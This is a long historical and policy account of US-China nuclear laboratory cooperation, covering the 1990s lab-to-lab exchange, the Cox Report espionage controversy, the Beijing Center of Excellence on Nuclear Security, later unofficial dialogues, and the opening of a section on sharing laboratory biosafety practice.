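In July 1994 Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Department of Energy to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control and nonproliferation. The directors of the American weapons laboratories proposed a program to CAEP in January 1995, and CAEP accepted. Prindle, a Sandia engineer who managed the program's projects, describes them in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998).

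The fullest account of the security rules comes from Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs in its arms control group. He wrote a chapter of a Stanford University critique, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*. A proposed activity had to pass through several layers of American control:

1. **Scientists** from the two countries suggested a project.
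2. **A steering committee** with one member from each of the three American laboratories put it into a work plan. Its chair spoke for all three, so the Chinese could not get a different answer from each.
3. **An interagency group**, led by the State Department, decided whether the subject was acceptable. It included the Departments of Energy and Defense, the arms control agency, and White House security and science staff.
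4. **Counterintelligence officers** checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, warned American travelers about likely approaches, and questioned them when they returned.
5. **The US embassy in Beijing** approved each trip.

In 1995 the interagency group allowed exchanges on four subjects: the protection and accounting of nuclear material, atmospheric science related to nonproliferation, ways to monitor nuclear materials and processes, and technical questions about verifying a nuclear test ban. It later added export controls on nuclear technology.

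Chinese visitors could enter only unclassified areas and, for reasons of protocol, the director's office. American delegations to China traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. They spoke English at meetings, even if they knew Chinese.

Each country paid its own costs, and no American money went to China. At its peak, the program paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, which was tiny compared with the work in Russia. Because the exchange was reciprocal, each side also had to contribute something.

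A steering committee of CAEP scientists coordinated China's side of the exchange. The military commission to which Qian belonged funded the work and gave final approval until a government reorganization in 1998. Both countries nevertheless called the exchange unofficial because government officials did not take part in the technical meetings.

Hecker complains that because of this supervision, his laboratory lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapon scientists and could not follow up on the research they had discussed. Before his October visit, Yang had advised him that he could deal directly with CAEP if he came as a scientist but would have to go through the military commission if he came as an official, with "no mixing". The American rules mixed the two roles thoroughly. Hecker had wanted a program that began with basic science, like the one with Russia.

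### The Beijing demonstration of 1998

The largest joint project showed Chinese officials and nuclear managers how to protect a store of nuclear material. It opened on July 21, 1998, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The three American laboratories and CAEP also took part. Scientists had traveled between the countries beforehand to agree on specifications.

The Chinese provided a vault-type room, the nuclear material in it, and instruments that identify and measure such material without damaging it. The Americans provided sensors to detect intruders, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software for measuring the material and keeping records of it. The demonstration combined these so staff could see in one place who had entered, whether an alarm had gone off, and how much material was there.

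Using a civilian laboratory let the two sides test a complete system without opening a Chinese weapons site. Everyone who took part knew the room's layout and alarms, but these revealed nothing about how CAEP guarded its own plutonium. The scientists also wrote a guide to the methods, in English and Chinese, that Chinese sites could use without foreign visitors.

However, the Americans could not find out how much the weapons sites used. Hecker believes CAEP eventually benefited through China's civilian institutes, but acknowledges that the Americans lost their direct connection before they could check.

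### The seismic study that China refused

In 1996 the Americans proposed recording the seismic waves from mining explosions in both countries and analyzing them together. The study had an arms control purpose because networks that monitor for secret nuclear tests also detect mine blasts, and analysts need to tell the two apart.

CAEP declined because it did not consider the work part of its job. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted and analyzed China's nuclear tests, objected because, according to Prindle, it feared the study might inadvertently reveal information that others could use to determine the yields of past tests.

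The physics of seismic measurement makes this fear plausible. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from a relation of this form:

M = a + b × log₁₀(W)

Here M is the magnitude of the seismic signal, W is the yield in kilotons, and b is typically about 0.75. The value of a depends on the rock around the explosion and on how much the ground weakens the waves before they reach an instrument.

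Foreign stations had recorded signals from Chinese tests, so analysts could measure M but were less sure about a. An error of 0.2 in a changes the yield estimate by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.8, so a 100-kiloton test might look like a 180-kiloton one. Good records of Chinese mine blasts could reduce this error by showing how the ground there weakens seismic waves. The rock Agnew had carried home from Lop Nur was useful for the same reason.

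China had no agreement to share test data like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1988. The proposed study called for the same kind of data from both countries, but it risked revealing a Chinese secret more than an American one because the yield ranges of American tests are public.

An American reviewer checking for warhead designs would have found nothing wrong with the study. The Chinese institute recognized the danger because it knew which old measurements others could combine with the new ones. Review therefore depends on each country checking proposals itself and accepting its partner's refusals. Discussions continued after the refusal, and by late 1998 the joint steering committee had put seismic work with the same institute on its list of possible next projects.

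### The Cox Report

The US House of Representatives had meanwhile set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox. It began in June 1998 by investigating American companies that launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and in October it added the nuclear laboratories to its investigation. The concern about the laboratories came from a Chinese informant who had approached the CIA in 1995 and handed over a Chinese document with information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles.

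The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a censored version in May. The report accused China of stealing design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Report Overview*. The public version covered seven warheads, including every type then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

The committee had also recommended a separate damage assessment, which intelligence agencies and the nuclear laboratories carried out, as the Carnegie Endowment (1999) reported. Admiral David Jeremiah led a panel of outside experts that reviewed the result. In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*, the six members state that they agreed with it. The two bodies differed in how much they were prepared to conclude:

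| Question | Cox committee | Intelligence agencies and Jeremiah panel |
|---|---|---|
| What did China obtain? | Classified information on seven warheads | Classified information that included at least basic design information on several modern warheads, possibly without blueprints |
| How did it help? | It saved China years of work, and China would use it in its next generation of weapons | It probably sped up some work, but China more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones |
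| Where did China's progress come from? | Emphasis on theft | Espionage, scientific contacts, publications and China's own work, in unknown proportions |

The public debate quickly focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. On March 6, 1999, the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from the laboratory, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Lee. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an insecure computer, but not with giving any of it to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count, and the judge apologized to him on his release.

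The newspaper admitted in 2000 that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, however, calls Lee's security violations "egregious" and thinks the charge of mishandling information understates them.

### Whether China stole secrets

China very probably stole nuclear secrets, although a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman denied in May 1999 that it had ever done so. The Jeremiah panel, which had access to the classified evidence, agreed that China had obtained weapon information through espionage.

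How much China stole is much less certain. Johnston and colleagues complain that the Cox committee gave readers no way to tell stolen information from published information or from what Chinese scientists had worked out themselves. They also found clear mistakes, such as the committee's statement that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. The United States had deployed three types. Only 35 of the public report's roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons.

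The Stanford critics had interests of their own. Di Capua worked in the laboratory group that ran the exchange, and the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky had long supported scientific contacts with China. The critics acknowledged that some of the committee's evidence might still be classified. But their main conclusion about uncertainty agrees with that of the intelligence agencies, which had seen classified evidence. In 2026, Hecker wrote that public information still does not show how much the stolen material helped China.

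### Whether the exchange was the route

The Cox committee linked the exchange to leaked secrets less directly than many later accounts suggest. It listed "extensive interactions" with scientists from the weapons laboratories among China's methods of collecting information, according to the copy of its findings in RRojas Databank's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information*. It also argued that visits let the Chinese meet American weapon scientists outside official sessions and choose whom to target. But Panofsky notes that the committee did not connect any particular loss to the open scientific exchanges.

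The dates are some of the best evidence that the W-88 leak did not come from the formal program. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Department of Energy counterintelligence officials first learned of the loss in 1992, but the State Department did not authorize the program until 1994. The program's permitted subjects also had little to do with warhead design, and Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, writes that the program was cleared of any part in the espionage scandal.

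The looser contacts of the 1980s are harder to rule out as a source of leaks. CAEP scientists visited Los Alamos before the interagency group existed, and the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* state that China had been trying to collect nuclear technology from American laboratories since at least the late 1970s. There is no public proof that a design leaked through these visits. Many other people could have leaked one, because the military and its contractors also held information about the W-88.

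The committee's point about targeting also deserves serious attention. Di Capua listed the same danger among the risks the program's managers recognized from the start. Reviewers can keep a secret out of a presentation, but a visitor can still learn who works on a subject, who seems unhappy and who has family in China. Background checks and debriefings reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

### Why the program could not survive the suspicion

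The exchange began to collapse before the Cox Report became public. Some of the report's conclusions came out in January 1999, and in February the Chinese seismic institute told the Americans that joint work would have to wait. The China Institute of Atomic Energy postponed an American visit. Sha Zukang, the head of arms control at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, canceled a trip to Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence there would inflame passions further.

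In Washington, government agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contacts. Both governments concluded, without needing proof of a leak, that meetings had become too politically risky. Di Capua had also listed this among the risks, warning that even an imagined security lapse could end the program or the scientists' careers.

The Jeremiah panel had recommended a separate assessment of the formal and informal laboratory contacts with China and Russia, and it mentioned their possible value for weapon safety, command and control, and nonproliferation. The Cox committee had itself complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such contacts against the benefits. According to Hecker, the government ignored the panel's advice.

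Some of those benefits were considerable. Busch cited estimates that China had 2 to 6 metric tons of plutonium and 15 to 25 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. Chinese officials had described their controls as similar to the former Soviet Union's, which had worked badly once the Soviet state weakened. Hsu argued in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control* (1999) for continued contacts because they strengthened the Chinese specialists who understood both the technology and the policy of arms control. Hsu had worked on the exchange at Sandia, so this was also a participant's view.

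### General Qian's two conditions

The laboratories tried to resume the exchange when relations improved. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear security agency, wrote to General Qian in late 2003 to propose it. In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that Qian wanted another letter, which had to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

Brooks got officials in the George W. Bush administration to agree that the work had been legal, but not that it had benefited the United States, because the Cox Report had convinced them otherwise. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

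Hu explained why the wording Qian demanded mattered. China's weapon scientists had been national heroes, but after the Cox Report many Chinese came to believe these scientists had built their bombs with stolen American designs. Even the scientists' relatives and friends seemed to believe it. A written statement from an American official that both sides had gained from the exchange would have helped restore the scientists' reputations, including Qian's own.

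The assessment that the Jeremiah panel wanted could have helped Brooks if it had found real benefits. Without it, his colleagues had no official finding to counter the accusation, and a letter praising the exchange would have looked like a concession to China. In 2008, Barack Obama had supported resuming laboratory exchanges, but his administration would not put the conditions in writing either. American laboratories continued to work on nuclear security with China's civilian institutes, while CAEP took little part.

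CAEP still had contacts with Russian weapons institutes. These had begun by 1993, when a Russian team traveled to Mianyang to calibrate sensors for high-pressure experiments. They dealt mostly with science relevant to weapons and much less with security and safeguards. In 2020 CAEP's president wrote to two Russian institutes about their continuing cooperation. The American withdrawal therefore ended the exchange that had the tightest limits on its subjects, and the United States lost one of its few views into the Chinese program.

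### What China wanted to learn

In July 2026 Hecker offered a different explanation of what Chinese scientists wanted from their American contacts. He argues that they were less interested in particular facts about weapons than in how American laboratories recruit people, organize research and connect experiments with computer models. A country that learns how to run a good laboratory can keep producing new knowledge, while stolen facts soon go out of date.

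He finds support in what CAEP did later. It rebuilt itself as a broad scientific laboratory, invested heavily in supercomputers and large experimental machines, and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students in December 2021. Scientists who returned from the United States brought stricter experimental habits and methods for checking computer codes. Hecker now considers China competitive in most technologies for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests, although it is still limited by how few tests it has run.

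This is an informed interpretation, but it relies heavily on one American's visits and on later events. A state can also try to learn how a laboratory works and steal a warhead design at the same time, and the Jeremiah panel's findings suggest that China did both.

Hecker thinks that tacit knowledge, such as how Americans planned an experiment or argued about a result, was worth more to China than particular secrets. If he is right, his argument helps defend the exchange against the charge of leaking designs, but a critic could reasonably answer that the exchange risked giving away something more valuable. The review system screened subjects and documents, but it had no way to screen what a visitor noticed about how Americans worked.

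The size and timing of the program make that answer less persuasive. A few scientists working on safeguards could have taught CAEP only a small part of what thousands of Chinese students learned at American universities. American laboratories had also described their approach to maintaining warheads in open publications. Most of CAEP's modernization came after the exchange ended, so the exchange probably made only a modest contribution.

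The Americans also meant to teach some of this "how". One of the program's stated goals was to show CAEP that arms control is an important job for a weapons laboratory. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, Americans explained how their weapons scientists help the US government control nuclear exports. Eighteen CAEP scientists made the 28-hour trip from Mianyang. At the end, a CAEP representative said they now had a "clear picture" of how the American government, laboratories and experts worked together.

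That lesson could help China stop dangerous exports and also make CAEP more effective. An exchange can reveal no warhead secrets and still make the partner more capable. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the partner learns and how much of it the partner would have learned anyway. A classification officer cannot decide that by checking documents.

### The case against cooperation today

Hui Zhang proposed resuming the exchange in 2014, starting with less sensitive subjects and perhaps later visiting selected sites. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* reported that Michael Auslin of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, feared a "Trojan Horse". He objected especially to letting Chinese specialists watch exercises in which mock attackers test the defenses of American civilian nuclear sites. This objection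 is strong because such exercises can reveal a site's weaknesses even if nobody discusses weapons.

Lora Saalman of the Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies found some of the proposals worth exploring but thought they would benefit China more than the United States. She said the Chinese wanted an official apology for the Cox Report, which is more than Hecker says Qian asked for.

The newest criticism concerns open research. In December 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the intelligence committees of Congress published *Containment Breach*, a report on the Department of Energy. According to the Washington Times (2025), investigators counted about 4,350 research papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that received the department's funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. They linked about 2,200 of these to China's defense research and industrial base.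 They were particularly concerned about ties to CAEP and seven universities that serve the Chinese military.

This case is easier to check than the one Cox made in 1999, because papers name their authors and institutions, so outsiders can verify the connections without seeing classified evidence. The critics also do not need to prove theft. They object that American taxpayers are paying for research that helps a rival's armed forces, and that objection applies even if every paper is unclassified. According to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that takes a hard line on China, an earlier inquiry by the same House committee found similar collaborations on hypersonic weapons, nuclear technology and artificial intelligence.

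A study by the private intelligence company Strider, which The Washington Times reported in 2023, found that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos went to China between 1987 and 2021 to assist with sensitive projects. Fifteen of them had been on the laboratory's permanent staff. This fits Hecker's view that returning scientists brought China something more lasting than documents.

Hecker thinks *Containment Breach* sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report". He responds that China has already caught up in many fields, and that the United States should protect the areas where it still leads but concentrate on moving faster. His point about China catching up does not fully answer the criticism, since a rival that has caught up can still benefit from American research. But a count of joint papers does not show how much any of them contributed to a weapon, or what the American authors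 learned from their Chinese colleagues.

The critics' evidence is also a poor argument against an exchange like that of the 1990s. They accuse the Department of Energy of supervising its research too loosely, but the earlier program had five layers of control for the equivalent of six full-time American scientists. Congress could demand stricter rules for ordinary research and, without contradicting itself, permit a small, closely supervised exchange on protecting nuclear material. Supporters of such an exchange would need the comparison of gains and losses that the Jeremiah panel requested in 1999 to defend it.

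## The US–China Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security

After the Cox Report, the United States and China continued to cooperate on nuclear security, but through civilian Chinese bodies and without the weapon scientists who had taken part in the 1990s. The largest result of this cooperation is a training center near Beijing that the two governments opened in March 2016.

This separation by institution is fairly easy to supervise, because nobody has to judge whether a question about a sensor comes too close to warhead design if the person answering has never worked on warheads. But it also excludes the sites that hold most of China's weapons-usable material, so much of the arrangement's value depends on whether civilian institutes pass on what they learn to military ones.

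### The agreement on peaceful uses

The legal framework predates the Cox Report. On October 29, 1997, the US Department of Energy and China's State Planning Commission signed an agreement of intent on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) lists the agreement's subjects as export controls, the protection and accounting of nuclear material, and technology for international inspections. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) dates the agreement to 1985, when the two countries signed a separate agreement on civil nuclear cooperation.

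The main Chinese partners were the China Atomic Energy Authority, a government agency, and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, the civilian laboratory that had hosted the 1998 demonstration. In 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration at the institute. Experts evaluated the protection of two buildings and installed an outdoor field for testing intrusion sensors. At workshops they discussed what kind of attacker a site should withstand, how to find its weak points and guard against dishonest employees. By March 2016 the two sides had held more than 50 training courses and technical exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's 2016 announcement of the center's opening.

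### Radioactive sources and the Beijing Olympics

Hospitals, factories and research centers use strong radioactive sources, for example to treat cancer or sterilize equipment. A terrorist could use ordinary explosives to scatter the radioactive material in a "dirty bomb". The sources cannot produce a nuclear explosion, however, and securing them is about as far from warhead design as any nuclear security work.

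Hecker recalls that his Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and that it took several visits to change their minds. The approaching 2008 Olympics made the danger more concrete. In *U.S. China Radiological Security Cooperation in Preparation for the 2008 Beijing Olympic Games*, Chong, Zhu and colleagues (2008) write that the two countries' radiological security work for the Games fell under the peaceful-uses agreement. Chong, Zhu and their colleagues came from the US Department of Energy, three American laboratories, the China Atomic Energy Authority and China's environmental protection agency.

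The teams improved physical protection at 11 facilities on eight sites, by Hecker's count, while Pregenzer counts seven sites. The facilities held radioactive sources totaling 7 million curies, compared with the several thousand curies typically in a hospital's cobalt machine for treating cancer. The teams also removed thousands of sources from 13 sites. China later asked for more upgrades and training.

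Even here the separation was not complete. Personal contacts from the 1990s helped start the civilian work. Hecker gives part of the credit to Du Xiangwan, whom he had met when Du was a deputy head of CAEP, China's weapons academy.

### The 2011 memorandum

At the first Nuclear Security Summit, in Washington in April 2010, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to build the center. Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Chen Qiufa, chairman of the China Atomic Energy Authority, signed a memorandum in January 2011. The White House's *U.S., China Sign Agreement to Establish Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security* announced the signing during Hu's state visit.

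The text, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with China, is short. Four of its provisions define the limits of the cooperation:

- **Secrets:** The two sides should not exchange classified information or state secrets. If one side marks other information as sensitive, the recipient must protect it and show it only to people who need it.
- **Equipment:** Neither side may pass on equipment without the written consent of whoever provided it.
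- **Money:** Both sides contribute, but they agree in writing before each phase who will do and pay for what.
- **Withdrawal:** A side that wants to leave should try to give 90 days' notice.

The memorandum does not exclude military sites, and it refers to the training needs of "China's nuclear complex" without limiting this to the civilian part. The ban on secrets ruled out much of what Americans could have learned at a weapons site, and CAEP was already absent because of the dispute over General Qian's conditions. The separation from military sites therefore came as much from politics as from the memorandum's text.

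### Who paid for the center and who runs it

*China, U.S. to Build Nuclear Security Center*, a news item reposted by Kearney (2011), reported that Beijing would bear most of the cost and the United States would supply equipment and know-how, though the final shares may have differed from this plan. The two agencies agreed on a budget in April 2012 and broke ground in October 2013. Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) called the center the largest nuclear program to receive direct funding from both governments.

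*An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016) describes more clearly how the Authority and its American partner divided the work. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center, part of the Authority, was responsible for building the complex and now runs it. The United States provided measuring instruments and certified reference materials, which are samples of precisely known composition used to check the instruments. Americans also helped write and teach the first courses.

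Sandia National Laboratories' *Chinese nuclear security center opens with help from Sandia Labs* lists Sandia, Los Alamos, two other American laboratories and a Pentagon agency as contributors. The separation between civilian and weapons work was therefore stricter on the Chinese side, which worked through civilian bodies, while much of the American expertise came from laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Staff at those laboratories know a great deal about guarding plutonium, and the United States had no reason to keep them away from a Chinese civilian site as long as they revealed no secrets.

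The arrangement also avoided the trouble the Pentagon had with its fencing in Russia, because the American instruments went into a building that foreigners can visit.

### What the center contains

The center covers 53,300 square meters about 35 kilometers southwest of central Beijing. Gu (2016), in *Introduction to China-US Center of Excellence (COE) on Nuclear Security*, and the center's own staff, Chen and Liu, in *SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building*, describe the main facilities:

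- **Measurement laboratories**, where staff analyze small samples of uranium and plutonium or measure a closed container from outside.
- **An equipment testing laboratory**, where they expose sensors and other devices to vibration, heat, salt mist, blown sand and electromagnetic interference.
- **A mock fuel factory and a mock storage bunker**, for practicing how to account for nuclear material and seal it.
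- **An outdoor test area** for intrusion sensors, with a training system for moving nuclear material by rail.
- **A guard training building** of 3,600 square meters, with a shooting range that can simulate wind, rain and snow.

One of the instruments is a calorimeter, which measures the heat that plutonium gives off as it decays:

mass of plutonium = measured heat / heat per gram

If the plutonium gives off 0.0025 watts per gram and the instrument reads 5 watts, the container holds 2,000 grams. The heat per gram depends on the mix of isotopes, so the staff have to measure that too. The same method would work on the plutonium core of a warhead, whose mass is secret. Trainees can learn the method on reference samples, whose composition is already known.

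### What a trainee learns

The center's protection courses rest on an idea that Sandia uses throughout its own work. A site is secure against a given attack if

time intruders still need after the first alarm > time guards need to stop them

Suppose intruders need one minute to cut a fence, two to cross a yard and six to break through a vault door, while the guards need seven minutes to arrive (all invented numbers). If a sensor detects the first cut in the fence, the intruders still have nine minutes of work left, so the guards can stop them in time. If the only alarm is on the vault door, the intruders need six more minutes and finish before the guards arrive. The site can fix this by moving the alarm outward, fitting a stronger door or stationing the guards closer.

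Sandia advised the Chinese on a protection system for a mock processing plant, where such reasoning can be tried out on real equipment. Guards train separately, and Chen and Liu describe an exercise in which instructors place human opponents and mechanical targets in rooms that imitate a nuclear facility. The trainees then split into groups, follow an assigned route and clear the rooms one by one within a time limit.

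Other trainees practice detecting missing material by accounting for mock nuclear material and its residues, according to Gaspar in *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre supports international training efforts*. Some material always sticks to pipes and tools. A plant that ignores these residues may suspect a theft that never happened, and a thief can pass off stolen material as residue.

None of these exercises requires the facts an attacker would most want, such as the thickness of a real vault door, the number of guards on a night shift or how long the guards take to reach the door. Trainees can put those numbers into the method after they go home. Using an invented site also avoids Michael Auslin's objection to letting Chinese specialists watch mock attacks on actual American plants. But foreign instructors don't find out whether trainees do the calculation at home or fix any weaknesses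 they find.

By about September 2019, the center had 26 courses, and more than 3,500 people had taken part in its activities, about 30 percent of them from other countries. That is roughly 1,000 people a year since the opening, half the capacity Xinhua had reported. The center was busy, but attendance is a poor measure of whether nuclear material became more secure.

### Whether better practice reached the weapons sites

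Hecker believes that CAEP's facilities were able to learn from China's civilian sector, especially the China Institute of Atomic Energy, and that four decades of work with Americans greatly improved security "at all Chinese nuclear sites". But he also admits that the Americans are "not sure how much" the defense complex adopted.

There are good reasons to think that some of this security knowledge reached China's military facilities. Zhang notes in *Continuing and Expanding U.S.-China Cooperation on Nuclear Security* that the China Atomic Energy Authority is responsible for controlling weapons-usable material in both civilian and military stocks, and that people from defense facilities took part in some of the exchanges. When the center opened, the authority's deputy director, Wang Yiren, was also deputy head of the state agency for the defense industry. The same security principles apply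 at civilian and military sites, since a vault door, for example, delays a thief equally well at either.

These links carry much less risk than a leak of design information, because they mainly pass on knowledge of how to prevent theft. They might still worry an American who supported the center because it was civilian, but the separation was meant to keep warhead secrets from getting out, and the United States had strong reason to want good security practices to reach weapons programs.

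In 2004, very few people at CAEP were in a position to take up the lessons and pass them on. Hu Side, its former director, told Hecker that year that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting and accounting for nuclear material and related tasks. Most of them were at a theoretical institute in Beijing, far from the main weapons site in Mianyang. The number may have grown since. Zhang also argues that indirect benefits will remain limited as long as nobody outside knows what problems the military sites have.

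The storage gate that stood open all day at one Russian site is another reason for caution. A civilian institute can pass a manual to a military one fairly easily, but the habit of closing the gate has to develop at the site itself. The best guess is that China's weapons sites adopted some equipment, rules and methods, but changed their everyday behavior less. If China published even the number of trainees from its defense sector, outsiders would have firmer evidence.

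### The Stanford workshops

Universities brought Chinese weapons staff back into talks with American experts. Between 2014 and 2019, Stanford held six workshops at its center at Peking University. The main Chinese partner was the Center for Strategic Studies at CAEP, the academy that official cooperation could not reach. Sandia experts took part, and a Defense Department program helped pay for the early work.

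Brandt and Hecker, who ran the project, had to choose subjects that were important but open to discussion, and to address American concern that technology would leak to China. They chose to discuss what a security system should achieve and to leave out its technical design. They reasoned that China could already build whatever equipment it wanted, so it was more useful to discuss which threats the equipment should counter.

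The workshops of August 2016 and December 2017 show how this worked:

1. Small groups of mostly young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists with different abilities might obtain radioactive material and spread it in a city. The organizers had invented the city and its region.
2. The participants compared the risks of the different attacks.
3. At the second workshop they added operational detail to several of the attacks, looking for moments when somebody could intervene.
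4. They received alternative sets of radiation detectors and judged which would be most likely to catch the material on its way.

Because the city was invented, nobody had to say where China or the United States had placed its own detectors. The exercise involved thinking up attacks, which is itself sensitive, but the participants were nuclear specialists and the subject was radioactive sources rather than bombs. The last two workshops covered North Korea, including how inspectors might verify that it had given up its weapons. The pandemic stopped the project in early 2020.

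Brandt and Hecker acknowledge that such a program's success is hard to measure. Their evidence of success is mostly good attendance, new professional relationships and requests from Chinese colleagues to continue. Hecker says both sides passed what they learned to their governments. He also cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of Lawrence Livermore, who found that unofficial nuclear talks with China had improved mutual understanding but brought no lasting change in policy.

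### The unofficial dialogue since 2018

American and Chinese experts have also met several times since 2018 in a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not represent their governments. The organizers are the Chinese body that runs the center, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. NTI says that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security.

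The most recent meeting, held at the center on July 28 and 29, 2026, covered artificial intelligence in nuclear security, the protection of new kinds of reactors, and international rules. Simon Thorpe of NTI reports that participants saw uses for AI in testing realistic threat scenarios and in accounting for material, particularly in transit. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors and staff who rely too much on a model. They agreed that humans must remain involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs the money and authority to govern such use.

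Both delegations recognized that small modular reactors may need extra protection that cancels much of their cost advantage. They also agreed that armed forces should never attack nuclear facilities.

Specialists can use such a meeting to stay in touch and work out proposals that officials may later adopt, but they cannot commit either government, exchange secrets or inspect a site. In July they agreed mostly on general principles, which are easier to accept than a plan for a particular building. Although the talks are labeled unofficial, one of the hosts belongs to a Chinese government agency. That probably gives Chinese officials a direct account of what was said and may make the Chinese participants more careful.

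### Whether the center shows durable cooperation

Brandt and Hecker see "encouraging durability" in three decades of technical ties. The civilian work outlasted the Cox Report, and the center still operates ten years after opening. In September 2019 it became part of an official partnership with the IAEA on nuclear security technology, and on a visit in May 2023 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, promised closer collaboration, as China Daily reported.

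Zhang took the opposing view in March 2016, the month the center opened. He wrote that the two countries had cooperated in every sector "except the one that arguably matters most: the military sector". China's defense sites hold most of its weapons-usable material and all of its nuclear weapons, and their laboratories had not formally joined the exchanges.

Zhang is right about the gap, but the center did not cause it. The United States and China had failed for years to agree on a letter that would have reopened contact with CAEP, so American officials were not choosing between a military program and a civilian one. The civilian sector also has dangerous material. China had a pilot plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and in 2015, with American help, it converted a research reactor to run without bomb-usable uranium. There is little sign that the two governments would have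 solved the harder problem without the civilian program, though a harsher critic could say that the program's success let them postpone it.

Later events weaken the claim of durability. When the center opened, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz expected a "terrific ongoing partnership" through the American laboratories, as Dong (2016) reported in *Nuclear training center on display*. Two years later, Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China. Yanliang Pan, writing in the Foreign Service Journal, attributes the restrictions to charges of technology theft and to fears that China would use civilian reactor technology for naval propulsion or other military purposes. Once American officials saw civilian technology as a military asset, having a civilian partner no longer offered much political protection. Thorpe thinks the two governments would find it extremely hard to build such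 a center together today.

The center has therefore lasted better as a Chinese institution than as a joint project. Working through civilian bodies let the two countries keep cooperating after a dispute over stolen secrets, but it could not protect that cooperation from their wider rivalry. More than 25 years of civilian work have also not reopened the weapons sites to Americans.

The center's buildings could still be used to test arms control monitoring. Pregenzer noted in 2011 that the planned test facilities closely resembled those Sandia uses for such tests, and suggested an exchange on protecting weapons and weapons material as a first step. Zhang later proposed starting with seals and remote monitoring for stored warheads. Specialists could try out both in the mock bunker without opening a real one. However, China would have to send people from its weapons program, and the United States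 would have to agree to work with them.

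## Sharing laboratory biosafety practice

The US–China nuclear security center protected weapons secrets mainly by excluding weapons institutes. Biologists cannot rely on exclusion as easily, because the same institute and the same basic science can serve medicine or weapons. But they can limit the subjects they share, so that one laboratory teaches another how to contain a virus without discussing what makes it dangerous.

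### Why containment can be taught

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000). Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet program's civilian front organization, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody had replaced it. A ventilation engineer could have warned them without knowing anything about anthrax.

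Most of what keeps a dangerous microbe inside a laboratory is similarly general:

- **Airflow:** Fans keep the pressure lower inside than outside, so that air leaks in rather than out. Exhaust air passes through fine filters.
- **Protective clothing:** In many of the most secure laboratories, staff wear sealed suits that a hose fills with clean air. If a suit tears, air blows out through the hole.
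- **Waste treatment:** Staff sterilize solid waste with steam, and a separate system uses heat or chemicals to treat the waste water.
- **Training and reporting:** Staff rehearse each procedure and emergency, and report near misses so that others can avoid them.

A standard high-efficiency filter stops at least 99.97 percent of particles of the size it catches least well. If air passes through two such filters that work independently, the fraction that gets through both is at most

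0.0003 × 0.0003 = 0.00000009

or 9 particles in 100 million. The calculation is the same whether the particles carry a cold virus or smallpox.

The separation between safety information and weapons information is not perfect. To disinfect a room, staff need to know how well a microbe survives outside the body, which a weapon maker would also like to know. Textbooks give this information for natural pathogens, but the people who made an altered strain may be the only ones who know how well it survives.

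Good containment also protects people who make weapons. A new filter at Sverdlovsk would have saved lives in the town, but the facility could have gone on handling anthrax. Americans who helped make Russian warheads safer accepted that Russia would keep them, since it was a recognized nuclear power. No government can openly accept another country's biological weapons in the same way, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them for everyone.

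### From fixed levels to risk assessment

Many countries sort laboratory work into four biosafety levels. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) summarizes the American version:

| Level | Agents | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Lab coat, gloves and eye protection at an open bench |
| 2 | Moderate risk of disease | A ventilated cabinet for work that may splash or release droplets |
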